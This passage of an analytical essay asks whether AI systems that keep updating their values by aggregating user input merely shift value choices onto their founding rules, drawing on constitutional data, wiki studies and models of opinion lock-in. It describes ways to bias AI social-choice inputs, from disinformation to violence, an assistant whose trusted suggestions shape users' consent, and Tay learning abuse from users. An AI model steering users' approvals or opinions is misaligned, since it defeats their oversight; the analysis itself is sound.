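Sometimes the levels converge on a number. Suppose she gives equal weight to two theories, one of which values an act at 10 and the other at 0. She is also unsure which of two methods to use for combining these values. One takes the average. The other is more cautious and takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest value. She applies both methods to the two values, then applies both again to the results, and so on.

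| Level | Averaging | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| In the limit | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, so she doesn't have to decide which method is right. The limit is a fixed point because neither method changes the values once they are equal. But convergence depends on the methods. If one always adopted the higher value and the other always adopted the lower, they would give 10 and 0 at every level.

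The calculation also requires that both theories measure value on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt is possible, and it requires a starting list of methods with weights. If she had considered only averaging, the answer would have been 5 instead of 3.33, so an infinite series of levels does not remove the influence of that list. Some philosophers avoid the series by holding that at least one norm applies to people whatever they believe about it.

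### Agreeing on a decision without a prior rule

Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) argue in *Social Mechanism Design* that fear of the regress is unfounded because people's preferences about rules have a limited and fairly orderly structure. Hardly anyone would insist on a Condorcet method for ordinary decisions, a points-based rule such as Borda for choosing the Condorcet method, and plurality for choosing the points-based rule. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, and a few well-organised groups with strange preferences might still cause trouble.

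One approach is to maximise the number of people who accept the decision, instead of looking for a final rule for choosing rules. Someone may accept a decision because they like the result or because they approve of the rule that produced it. Suppose two of three friends want to eat at one restaurant, and the third prefers another but thinks the majority should decide. All three accept the first restaurant, although their reasons differ and they have never agreed on a rule for choosing rules.

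Such agreement is not always possible. If 100 people care only about the rule, and each will accept just one of 50 possible thresholds, the best choice may satisfy only two of them. Abramowitz and Mattei show that universal acceptance is possible in some circumstances, including under some procedures for amending a constitution. A critic can still point out that they take the people, the possible rules and the aim of maximising acceptance as given, and that counting acceptances gives everyone equal weight.

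A community with no rule could start from a principle instead of a vote. Suppose five founders agree that a voting threshold for later proposals should take effect only if at least that many people support it. Three of them favour 5 and two favour 3, as in the first committee. Only three people want a threshold of 4 or more, so neither 4 nor 5 has enough support. All five want at least 3, so they start with 3.

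In the first committee, three members could immediately vote to replace a threshold of 3. They can't if the founders' principle also governs amendments, because raising the threshold to 4 then takes four votes. The same people with the same preferences therefore keep the threshold of 3 under one amendment rule and abandon it under the other. The founders reached their threshold without voting on how to vote, but they had to agree on the principle first.

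## How far the starting rules determine later ones

The five founders who agreed on a threshold of 3 had settled only their first rule. The strong relocation claim holds only if that rule keeps controlling the group's decisions long after newcomers have joined and opinions have changed. That depends on how often groups replace their rules and how much the old rules influence the new ones.

### A model with two rules

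Suppose a network always uses one of two aggregation rules, P or Q. In any round when P is in force, the network replaces it with Q with probability 0.1. When Q is in force, it switches back to P with probability 0.2. If x_t is the probability that P is in force in round t, then

x_(t+1) = 0.9x_t + 0.2(1 − x_t) = 0.2 + 0.7x_t

The 0.2 is the same for a network that starts with P and one that starts with Q, so each round multiplies the gap between their probabilities by 0.7. After ten rounds, the gap is 0.7^10, or less than 3 percentage points.

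| Round | Chance of P after starting with P | Chance of P after starting with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 83% | 34% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 68% | 65% |

Suppose that in each round a network has a chance a of replacing rule P with Q, and a chance b of replacing Q with P. After t rounds, the chance of using P differs by (1 − a − b)^t between a network that started with P and one that started with Q. If the network can't replace either rule, a and b are both zero and it keeps the rule it started with. If it can replace P but not Q, it eventually ends up with Q whichever rule it started with. For example, if a is 0.1, a network that starts with P has a 35% chance of still using it after ten rounds, but only a 0.5% chance after fifty.

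In that last case, the first rule stops mattering, but whoever made Q irreplaceable has decided the outcome. An objector could say something similar about the first case, because both networks end up using P two thirds of the time, a fraction that depends on the probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The designers influence those probabilities when they write the amendment rule, but they don't control them completely, because the probabilities also depend on what the members want.

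The model assumes that the network is as likely to replace P in the hundredth round as in the first. If members get used to P or build other rules on top of it, P could become safer with age. Suppose the chance of replacing it halves with every round it survives, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 and so on. The probability that the network never replaces P is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

The network could replace P in any round, but it probably never will. The model also leaves out what the network does under each rule, which a later rule may not be able to undo. For example, adopting Q would not restore a forest that the network cut down under P.

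### How long national constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of the 792 constitutional systems it counts and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by the same scholars, reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years.

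The risk that a constitution will be replaced differs greatly between countries, so a designer can't assume that an AI network would face the global average risk. If the risk were the same everywhere and in every year, a median lifespan of 19 years would mean a risk of about 3.6% a year, and fewer than 3% of constitutions would last 100 years. But the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that the constitutions in force in Western Europe, the United States and Canada have a mean age of 105.

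Elkins and colleagues count a constitutional change as a replacement only if the people making it do not follow the existing amendment procedure. The framers of the United States Constitution, for example, ignored the procedure in the Articles of Confederation. So in most of these 792 cases, the old amendment rule did not authorise the new constitution. This is strong evidence that founders often fail to bind later generations, although members of an AI network may not be able to disregard its software the way people can disregard a legal text.

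Replacing a constitution doesn't always change much. Across 92 features, new constitutions have a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replace, compared with 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. Part of the 0.53 probably reflects features that most constitutions share rather than inheritance. A country can also replace its constitution without changing how it is governed. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian throughout. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy but kept the constitution that the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned in 1980, with significant amendments.

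They trace most replacements to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and introduced another. They also find that constitutions that are easier to amend last longer, since a leader who can change a rule legally has less reason to scrap the whole document. Founders who want most of their text to survive may therefore do better to let others change parts of it.

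### Whether a strict amendment rule prevents amendment

A high threshold for amendments may do little to help founders keep control. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argue that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often it amended its previous constitution, predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. In their data on 790 constitutions, the effects of the formal rules were never statistically significant and often had the wrong sign. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture*, also note that measures of formal difficulty often fail to predict how frequently countries amend.

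In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) disputes the result. He argues that a past amendment rate doesn't measure culture, and that including it in the analysis makes the effect of the formal rules look smaller than it is. For example, if a country kept a strict amendment rule from its old constitution in its new one, the old rate would already reflect that rule. He also objects to including dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore the constitution.

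Tsebelis studied 94 democracies. He built an index of how hard each constitution is to amend and asked experts to rate the significance of the amendments. Countries with strict rules rarely made significant amendments. Countries with lenient rules made more on average but varied widely, because a lenient rule permits change without causing it. An analysis that fits a single line to the data can miss this difference in variation.

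His results are more plausible than the claim that amendment rules don't matter, but they don't prove that strict rules cause stability. Countries that were already satisfied with their constitutions might have chosen stricter rules, and some of the significance ratings came from a single expert. His results may still be a better guide to AI networks than the data on all constitutions, because software that enforces its own rules resembles a government that obeys its constitution.

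### Early rules and early leaders on wikis

Rules can also persist where they are fairly easy to change. On Wikipedia, any user can create a page that proposes or explains a norm. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) studied 1,976 such pages from the English edition and the 17,235 links between them. They measured a page's importance by the chance that someone following links at random would land on it.

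All 20 of the most important pages in 2015 dated from 2006 or earlier. Eleven dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of the active users it had at its peak in March 2007. They include the policies that articles should be neutral and verifiable. For pages that existed in 2001, importance that year correlated at 0.87 with importance in 2015.

This looks like the version of the two-rule model in which P becomes safer with age, but age alone doesn't explain it. Many old pages never became important, and age did not significantly predict importance once Heaberlin and DeDeo controlled for other factors, such as a page's number of editors. They suggest that the early norms may have lasted because they worked well, or because people who disliked them never joined. Newcomers may also reinterpret a norm instead of replacing it. The study measures links, so a page could keep its place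 in the network while editors changed what it required.

Early norms can still favour the people who wrote them. Heaberlin and DeDeo imagine a group of students with flexible hours who come to expect quick replies to criticism. Later users with full-time jobs would be at a disadvantage in every dispute, even if they spent as many hours a week on the site. An AI network could have the same problem if it held frequent votes at short notice.

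Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, studied the people in power rather than the norms. They tested the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", which predicts that a small group of early members will take control as an organisation grows. Their data cover every edit to 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, from the company's founding in 2004 until April 2010.

| As a wiki grew | Estimated effect |
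|---|---|
| New administrators | The odds of adding one fell to 0.81 times their previous level for each log unit of growth in contributors |
| Administrators' activity | Their administrative edits rose by 3% for each 1% increase in accounts |
| Reversals | Administrators reversed 5% more edits by experienced users for each 1% increase in accounts |

If the logs are natural, a wiki that grew from 100 contributors to 1,000 would have about 0.62 times its previous odds of adding an administrator. The second estimate allows for total administrative editing and the third for total edits by experienced users, so the wiki's growth alone does not explain these estimates. But a reversal isn't always an abuse of power. A larger wiki may have stricter standards, and its experienced users may want administrators to enforce them.

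Software may be part of the explanation. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, cites Nathan Schneider's argument that online platforms encourage "implicit feudalism" by giving administrators and moderators more access than other users. On this view, a community's software may set its most important starting rule before its members have agreed on anything.

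Shaw and Hill note that some wikis were more democratic than others, so early control is only a tendency. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) found a more equal arrangement in projects of the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers write free software. More rules applied to ordinary participants than to administrators, but the rules for participants were no more restrictive. However, that study examined written rules, while the Wikia data cover what administrators did.

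### Votes for women and fear of the next step

Seth Baum used women's suffrage to show that an existing electorate decides who joins it. Switzerland is an unusually clear example because it put the question directly to its male voters. In 1959, about two thirds of those who voted rejected women's suffrage in national elections, but in 1971 about two thirds approved it. Only men could vote on the question both times, so the rule about who could vote can't explain why the result changed.

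Critics of the strong relocation claim can point out that an all-male electorate ended its own monopoly on voting. Supporters can reply that the old rule excluded women for another 12 years, a long time for those affected, and let them campaign but not vote on the question. Both accounts are accurate, but they differ on whether "determining" later rules means fixing what those rules eventually are or controlling how long the change takes.

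Once women could vote, about half the electorate had a direct reason to keep the new rule. The case therefore resembles the version of the model in which the network can replace P but hardly ever replaces Q. But the first step is not guaranteed. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men voted as late as 1990 to keep women out of cantonal votes, and Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had to overrule them.

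People may also keep a rule that nobody likes best. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain this with a model in which groups look ahead to what a change will lead to. Suppose a country can have one of three systems, with these benefits in each round (the numbers are only an illustration):

| System | Who can change it | Elite | Middle class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 5 | 1 |
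| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 6 | 3 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 2 | 4 |

Both groups prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one. But if the elite introduces it, the middle class will have the power to move on to democracy in the next round. The elite would then get 6 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 5 in every round. If it values each round at δ times the one before, it gains from the change only if

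6 + 2δ/(1 − δ) > 5/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ < 1/4, so the elite will refuse unless it cares very little about the future. Here the old rule survives even though everyone prefers the same alternative, unlike a self-stable rule, which survives because too few people prefer any alternative.

The founders of an AI network could be in the elite's position. They might want to give users a vote, since this would make the network more useful to everyone, but refuse because users could then vote to remove them. A credible guarantee that control would stay shared would remove this fear. Entrenching shared control can therefore sometimes make it easier to abandon a rule that gives the founders sole control.

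### Changing the people who vote

These examples mostly treat people's opinions as independent of the system that collects them. In the notation used so far, v_t comes from outside. An AI system that talks to its members every day can affect what they want, so a more realistic description adds

v_(t+1) = H(v_t, a_t)

Here H describes how the members' values change in response to one another and to the system's behaviour. The starting rules shape a_0, which influences v_1, and v_1 affects later behaviour and later amendments. Suppose 55% of members want to replace a rule and a simple majority is enough. If conversations with the system persuade 2% of the remaining supporters to change sides in each round, support falls below 50% after five rounds. The amendment would have passed at the start but now fails, although nobody has changed the amendment rule.

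People can exploit the same weakness deliberately. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) classifies the ways of doing so by which part of the process they affect and by whether they change its design or the people it applies to.

| Part of the process | Changing the design | Changing the people |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill opponents, or frighten them away from voting |
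| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Spread disinformation, or force people to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, because Baum treats every change to aggregation as a change of design |

Designers may be able to bias the result without breaking any ethical rule. If there are several defensible ways to decide who counts, they can work out which one favours their own views and then defend it on principle.

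Baum's most extreme example has two countries. One invests in AI and builds a very powerful system that will follow the values of everyone alive. The other invests in weapons and kills the first country's population. If the system follows its rules exactly, it will then serve the attackers. Baum thinks states would rarely kill on this scale just to influence an AI, but they might be tempted to if the AI were powerful enough to decide the future.

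Past violence can affect a system in the same way before anyone builds it. Baum points out that genocide and disease left Indigenous peoples a small minority in the Americas. He says they tend to place more value on nature and future generations for their own sake, so a system that counts everyone now alive will give those concerns less weight than it would have without the killings. Violence can also undo an extension of the vote, as when white Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, used it to stop Black Americans from voting. So the version of the model in which Q is permanent is too optimistic about expansions of standing.

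Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers good, so designers need a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable. One test is whether the influence improves the rules on standing, measurement or aggregation. By that test, the campaign for women's suffrage was good if an electorate that includes women is better. But if only living adults have standing, the test doesn't condemn killing opponents, because the dead no longer count. Existing laws might forbid the killing, but in an authoritarian country those laws may not come from any vote.

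He concludes that society's combined values can't supply this standard or the first rule of standing, so designers must specify both. This conclusion alone doesn't support the strong claim, because a standard against killing voters still lets them decide almost everything else.

### Feedback between a model and its users

Language models can influence people's opinions without anyone intending it. Developers train the models on people's opinions, people consult the models, and developers then collect people's opinions again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lock a population into false beliefs.

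In their mathematical model, one AI advises N − 1 people who are all estimating the same quantity. Each person makes private observations and reports an overall opinion to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Each person then treats that result as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinion, so they count the same evidence twice.

Let λ_1 be the weight that the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ_2 the weight that each person gives the AI's. If the AI reports one extra unit of confidence, each of the N − 1 people adopts λ_2 of it and reports that back, and the AI accepts λ_1 of each report. One unit therefore returns as (N − 1)λ_1λ_2 units. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

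(N − 1)λ_1λ_2 > 1

Above this threshold, repeated opinions gain weight exponentially, while the evidence from private observations grows only linearly. Early errors therefore eventually outweigh everything people observe later. With 100 people, the threshold is crossed when both weights exceed 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the model, all 15 runs converged on a wrong answer with the left side at 1.1, while runs at 0.9 approached the right one.

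The proof assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating their own views and that the weights stay the same, though people may give each member less weight as a group grows. It also concerns a quantity with a true value. Where people disagree about values and have no agreed standard, the same mathematics could show that early opinions would dominate, but not that they were mistaken.

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with language, in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of four topics, the group converged, usually near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the set-up favoured convergence, because the experimenters told the agents how much to trust the authority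 and gave them no new evidence from outside.

The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. If developers were feeding users' opinions back to them, this variety might start falling faster after each new version of the model.

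| Test on moral, political and religious ideas | Change in variety on the main measure |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 users over the whole period | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 users over the whole period | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version changes | Turned downward all three times |
| Individual heavy users after version changes | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) |

The three downward turns are suggestive but have other possible explanations. People may have started using a new version for different tasks, and what someone types into a chatbot is limited evidence of what they believe. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI trained its models on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety fell, and call their evidence preliminary. Researchers have studied similar effects in recommendation systems for longer. Some studies found echo chambers and others found the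 opposite, and reviews have not settled the matter.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable, because even asking people what they want can change the answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both contain the same information. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how AI systems affect people's preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. The paper offers a framework but no experiment. Somebody would also have to specify what counts as reflection.

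A network could test whether it was influencing its members by randomly choosing some people to vote without using the system for a year and comparing their answers with everyone else's. Qiu and colleagues want similar randomised experiments. If the two groups answered differently, the members would still have to decide whether the system had misled its users or taught them something. A vote could not settle that neutrally, because the result might depend on which group had more votes.

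## What is gained by specifying a procedure instead of values

Even a network whose members can change every rule starts with rules that somebody gave it. Supporters of continuous value integration can accept this and argue that fixing a procedure in advance is safer than fixing values. People may find a procedure easier to agree on, they can use it to correct mistakes later, and they can check whether the system follows it. Each of these advantages exists only in some designs.

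### Specifications that stop updating

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the fault lies in closure, the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs, and not in specification itself. His argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale.
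- An AI system in wide use changes what the values it was trained on mean in practice.

Each has a partial remedy, but he thinks the remedies undermine one another in a closed system. For example, developers can keep several values separate instead of merging them into one score. But the system must still pick one action, which requires weighting the values. Developers cannot determine the right weighting from data about people's choices.

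His example of the third problem is consent. Developers train an assistant to get users' explicit approval before it acts. Users come to trust the assistant and approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still meets its definition of consent, but the definition doesn't distinguish a free choice from one that the relationship produced. Training it on more approvals would not help, because it is unclear whether users gave them freely.

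Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds of closure. The last column applies them to a network that keeps collecting inputs under a fixed aggregation rule.

| Kind | What it means | Fixed rule, changing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The model's weights stay the same after training | Depends on the design |
| Objective | The target that the system optimises stays the same | The target changes, but the way of deriving it does not |
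| Oversight | People stop monitoring and correcting the system, or do so only as a formality | Depends on the operators |
| Conceptual | The system cannot revise the categories in which it interprets values | Depends on whether participants can introduce new categories |

In the notation used so far, such a network follows a_t = F(v_t; θ_0). Its target may change with each day's vote, but the map from votes to targets stays the same.

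Spizzirri calls a system closed if it has both objective and conceptual closure, and open only if it can revise both its objective and its concepts. A system that can revise only one is therefore neither. Whether a system with a fixed aggregation rule counts as closed, open or neither depends partly on how one describes its objective, which changes if it is this round's winning policy but stays the same if it is "whatever the rule selects".

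He would probably choose the second description, judging by how he treats similar designs. In an assistance game, an AI system is uncertain what a person wants and learns from her behaviour. He still counts the system's objective as fixed, because the system always uses the same kind of model of her preferences. He also says that retraining on new data "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot".

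Conceptual closure depends more on measurement than on aggregation. Freedman's design is closed by Spizzirri's test because jurors cannot express a concern that its fixed reward bases leave out. The participants in Anthropic's exercise wrote statements in their own words, so even under the same aggregation rule they could have introduced a category that the organisers had not considered. A network that votes on freely written proposals is probably neither closed nor open by Spizzirri's test.

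Letting members amend θ_t would make the network more open. Spizzirri might still object, because he wants a specification that is never fixed between updates. No computer program can literally do this, since it always applies some version of its rules until the next change. But he says the frequency of updates matters less than whether interaction with people constitutes a system's values or only supplies data about them. A binding vote arguably does better on this point than a survey, because it can make something the group's decision rather than only give evidence of what the group wants.

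He also considers the proposal to "encode the procedure, not the content". He replies that philosophers disagree about which procedure is right and that data about behaviour can't settle the disagreement, which amounts to the weak relocation claim. But his conclusion covers only a closed specification of a procedure, so it doesn't rule out a procedure that its members can amend.

Spizzirri's diagnosis of the problem is more convincing than his solution. His single-author preprint, first posted in 2025 and revised in April 2026, leaves the tests of an open system to later papers in a planned series of six. He admits that critics could call "open specification" a placeholder for a solution, and that the rules for monitoring an open system might close it again. He expects its failures to be manageable because people could watch its values develop, as they watch a child's. But adults understand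 far more than the young children they supervise, and the people supervising an advanced AI system might not have that advantage. He also thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, so a spelling checker would gain little from rules its users could amend.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which decision rule a self-interested person would choose. Suppose a group has n members and a decision needs N votes. The rule imposes two kinds of cost on her:

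- C(N) is the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her interests. It falls as N rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when she can block anything.
- D(N) is the time and effort she expects to spend on reaching agreement. It rises with N.

She prefers the N that minimizes C(N) + D(N). For example, a group of ten might have C(N) = (10 − N)² and D(N) = 6N.

| Votes needed | Expected harm | Cost of deciding | Total |
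|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 6 | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| 7 | 9 | 42 | 51 |
| 8 | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| 9 | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

She would choose a threshold of 7, or 9 for decisions that could do three times as much harm. An AI network could likewise require more votes to change how it handles weapons research than to change its tone.

This calculation does not include what she wants the group to decide. If nobody can foresee which side they will be on, an environmentalist and a fast driver may expect the same costs from each rule and agree on 7, even though they disagree about how the car should drive. They can then agree on the rule more easily than on the outcome.

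This uncertainty may not last. Suppose three of the ten members discover that the other seven vote together on everything. They now know that they will always lose under a threshold of 7, so they want 8, which would give them a veto.

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, raised this difficulty for political science in general. Theorists had found that majority rule often has no stable winner, because for every option there is another that some majority prefers. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, the same instability affects all rules under which nobody has a veto. Some political scientists attributed the stability of real legislatures to institutions such as committees that can block bills in their area and a Speaker who sets the agenda. Riker answered that people choose institutions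 too, and in a 1982 reprint of the article he calls institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". Those who keep losing learn which rules make them lose and try to replace them.

On this view, agreement on a procedure only postpones disagreement about outcomes. California's school bonds fit this pattern, since a majority lowered the threshold that had kept bonds from passing. But Riker's reply also counts against the strong relocation claim, because if losers can contest a rule until they replace it, whoever wrote the rule does not control what the group eventually decides. Even a temporary agreement is useful, because it lets people with opposing aims make decisions together while it lasts.

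In an AI network, uncertainty about who a voting rule will favor might not last long, since anyone who has the participants' rankings can work out who would win under each rule. Publishing the rankings makes the result easier to check, but it also makes it easier to choose a rule for the result it gives.

### Correcting mistakes about values

Suppose that developers who fix values once have a chance q of getting them wrong, and that the system then keeps those values permanently. A network that updates its values corrects wrong ones with probability c in each round, but it also replaces right ones with wrong ones with probability e. In the long run, the share of rounds in which its values are wrong is

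e/(e + c)

If q is 0.3, c is 0.2 and e is 0.02, the network is wrong about 9% of the time, compared with a 30% chance that the fixed values are wrong. If e is 0.1 instead, the network is wrong about 33% of the time, so fixing values once would be slightly better. Updating is an advantage only if the network corrects mistakes often enough to make up for the new ones it makes. ("Right" and "wrong" assume a standard that the members may not share, but anyone who has one can put in their own numbers.)

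Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows that continually updating a system's behaviour in response to people can make it worse. Seth Baum explains that Tay learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it, and that a vocal minority taught it to use obscenities, although many people did not want this.

The more serious reply is that a mistake in the correcting procedure may be permanent. Let r be the chance that the network's procedure can never correct a wrong value, while new mistakes still occur. Such a network eventually has the wrong values for good, so the overall long-run chance of wrong values is

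r + (1 − r) × e/(e + c)

With e at 0.02 and c at 0.2, this is below 30% only if r is less than 0.23. The case for a procedure therefore depends on being fairly confident that it can correct mistakes, which is less demanding than being certain that it is the best procedure.

Spizzirri's consent example suggests how a procedure might fail in this way. Users who approve whatever a trusted assistant suggests may also approve its suggestions about its own rules. The vote meant to correct the problem would then have the same problem. Asking people who don't use the assistant could reveal it, but that would help only if the rules let somebody act on their answers.

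"Fixed" values are rarely permanent either, because developers retrain and replace their models. Spizzirri thinks current methods work as well as they do partly because developers keep doing this. The network's advantage over these models is that its members may be able to start a correction themselves, while users of an ordinary model have to wait until the developer decides that one is worth the cost.

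### Checking what the system does

A clear voting rule is easy to check. If a proposal needs 70 votes out of 100 and takes effect with 64, anyone who can see the ballots can tell that the rule was broken. A written value is harder to check. Spizzirri points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless leaves the conflict between the two unresolved. A model trained on that instruction has to develop some weighting between them, and even its designers can't read that weighting from its parameters.

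Baum and Slavkovik reply that aggregation rules are often hidden in the same way. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues needed a mathematical proof to identify the voting rule that ordinary reward training approximates. Hidden rules can sometimes be discovered, then, but few participants could be expected to do so.

Their reply shows that explicit rules have the advantage of being open to inspection, whether they describe a procedure or a set of values. A developer who publishes a list of values and a formula for combining them would be easier to hold to account than one whose network learned its aggregation rule. Baum and Slavkovik also want people to be able to trace a decision to its justification, challenge it and have it corrected. Publishing a rule helps people trace a decision but does not guarantee that they can challenge or correct it, since the operators may be the only ones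 able to change the rule, as in Freedman's design.

### Rights that no vote can override

Designers can also limit what any procedure may do. Suppose the system may only take actions from a set S, and no action in S can harm anyone by more than L. Then the system can't harm anyone by more than L in a single round, even if its aggregation rule is bad or people submit hostile inputs. The designers don't need to know in advance which rule will fail. If S excludes persecution, for example, the 51% majority in Cederborg's case cannot choose it.

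The limit also has to cover repeated decisions. If S allows the network to take at most 1% of a person's savings in each round, a hostile majority could take about 63% of those savings in a hundred rounds, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Such guarantees are specified values. Somebody has to decide which harms count, how large L may be, and who interprets the words in a case nobody foresaw. But the guarantees still specify much less than a full set of values, because S may leave millions of choices open.

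Some guarantees specify who decides a matter and leave the outcome to that person. Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, for example, reserves some matters for individuals. In an example from Baum and Slavkovik, someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong wants their phone to block such images. Following the average opinion of all users would violate this person's autonomy. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that in shared systems, a doctor or a representative of the people affected might have a similar power to block a decision. The designers would still have to decide which matters belong to whom.

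Guarantees can conflict. Seth Baum imagines one person who believes nobody may pollute excessively, and another who believes nobody may be denied the right to drive however they like. A system that guaranteed both would have no permitted response to a driver who chose to pollute excessively. Measuring how strongly the two people feel would not help if each treats their principle as infinitely important, and limiting that importance would misrepresent them both.

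A guarantee may also protect one minority at other people's expense. A 1787 compromise gave each US state two senators, partly to protect small states. As Seth Baum notes, this gives people in small states more representation per person. Because Article Five entrenches this rule, people who now consider it a mistake can do little about it. This is a reason to keep the list of permanent guarantees short, and to protect less certain ones with a high threshold for changing them. Yudkowsky's fear of getting three out of ten rights wrong is a better argument for a short list than for no list.

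### Fixing values once raises the same questions

As Seth Baum points out, an AI system that maximises welfare needs answers to much the same questions as one that follows votes, so the objection does not by itself favour fixing values once.

| Question | Network that votes | System that maximises welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Whose votes count? | Whose welfare counts? |
| Measurement | How do people express their values? | How does the system measure welfare? |
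| Aggregation | Majority rule, the Borda count or something else? | Total welfare, average welfare or priority for the worst off? |
| Change | Who can amend the rules? | Can anyone replace the goal? |

Whether a system follows votes or maximises welfare, someone must decide whether to count copies of AI systems. Suppose a policy reduces the welfare of 100 people by one unit each and raises the welfare of 1,000 copies of an AI system by 0.2 units each. If the copies can vote, they win by 1,000 to 100. If their welfare counts, the policy raises total welfare by 100 units, so a welfare-maximising system adopts it too.

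Baum nevertheless says that the difficulties of social choice strengthen the case for predetermined values. This is true for designers who hoped that social choice would spare them ethical decisions, but it doesn't show that predetermined values are better overall. Predetermined values also need justification, and Baum says that providing it may not be very different from justifying decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation.

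### A test for the word "only"

People can test the "only" in the strong relocation claim by making two comparisons for a particular system:

- Keep people's opinions the same, change the rules, and count how many decisions change.
- Keep the rules the same, change people's opinions, and count how many decisions change.

If changing people's opinions never changes a decision, the rules have settled everything, and continuous value integration does only relocate specification to them. If it often does, the inputs have an effect of their own. The comparison has to hold opinions fixed rather than recorded inputs, because the constitutional layer also determines how the system measures opinions. Recording the environmentalist's driving instead of asking her about it changes the input but not her opinions, so it counts as a change of rules.

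Freedman's trial with ten candidate answers on women's rights provides enough data for a small version of the test, using her four voting rules and the three juries from single periods. (The mixed jury is left out here because it repeats the other three.)

| Comparison | Pairs | Pairs with different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Same jury, different voting rule | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Same voting rule, different jury | 12 | 9 (75%) |

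Both the jurors and the rule mattered, so "only" is wrong for this trial. But the percentages depend heavily on the choice of juries. Two of the juries consisted of simulated people from earlier centuries, and juries drawn ten years apart would probably disagree less. A critic could also raise the first percentage by including voting rules that nobody would use. A fair test needs rules that people seriously propose and opinions that real populations hold or might soon hold.

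In Ali and colleagues' experiment, toxicity depended more on how the researchers handled disagreement than on whether men or women gave the ratings. If a system's decisions followed the same pattern, it would be fair to say that its aggregation rules mattered more than its inputs. That would support the claim that continuous value integration mostly relocates specification to those rules, but not that it does nothing else.

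The result will also vary with the subject. If all 100 members want a car to save energy, every ordinary voting rule gives that answer, and if they all change their minds, the answer changes with them under every such rule. The answer then depends entirely on the members' opinions, not on the choice of rule. That choice matters more for a group like the PRISM jurors, who agreed about very little. An average over all subjects could hide this difference, so testers should report contested moral questions separately.

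The rules also affect whose change of mind matters. Suppose a chatbot like Tay has 1,000 users. Fifty of them send 100 abusive messages each, and the other 950 send two polite ones each. Abusive messages make up 72% of what the chatbot learns from if every message has equal weight, but 5% if every user does. If the fifty became polite, the chatbot would change greatly under the first rule but little under the second. Testers would therefore need to change the opinions of different groups separately, since a system might respond readily to a few heavy users but hardly at all to everyone else.

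If real inputs collected over several years hardly change any decisions, the rules may give the inputs too little influence, or people's values may have stayed much the same. Testers can tell these apart by running the system on invented inputs, for example with half the members' rankings reversed. If the decisions change, the rules do let inputs affect decisions, and the network has had little to update so far.
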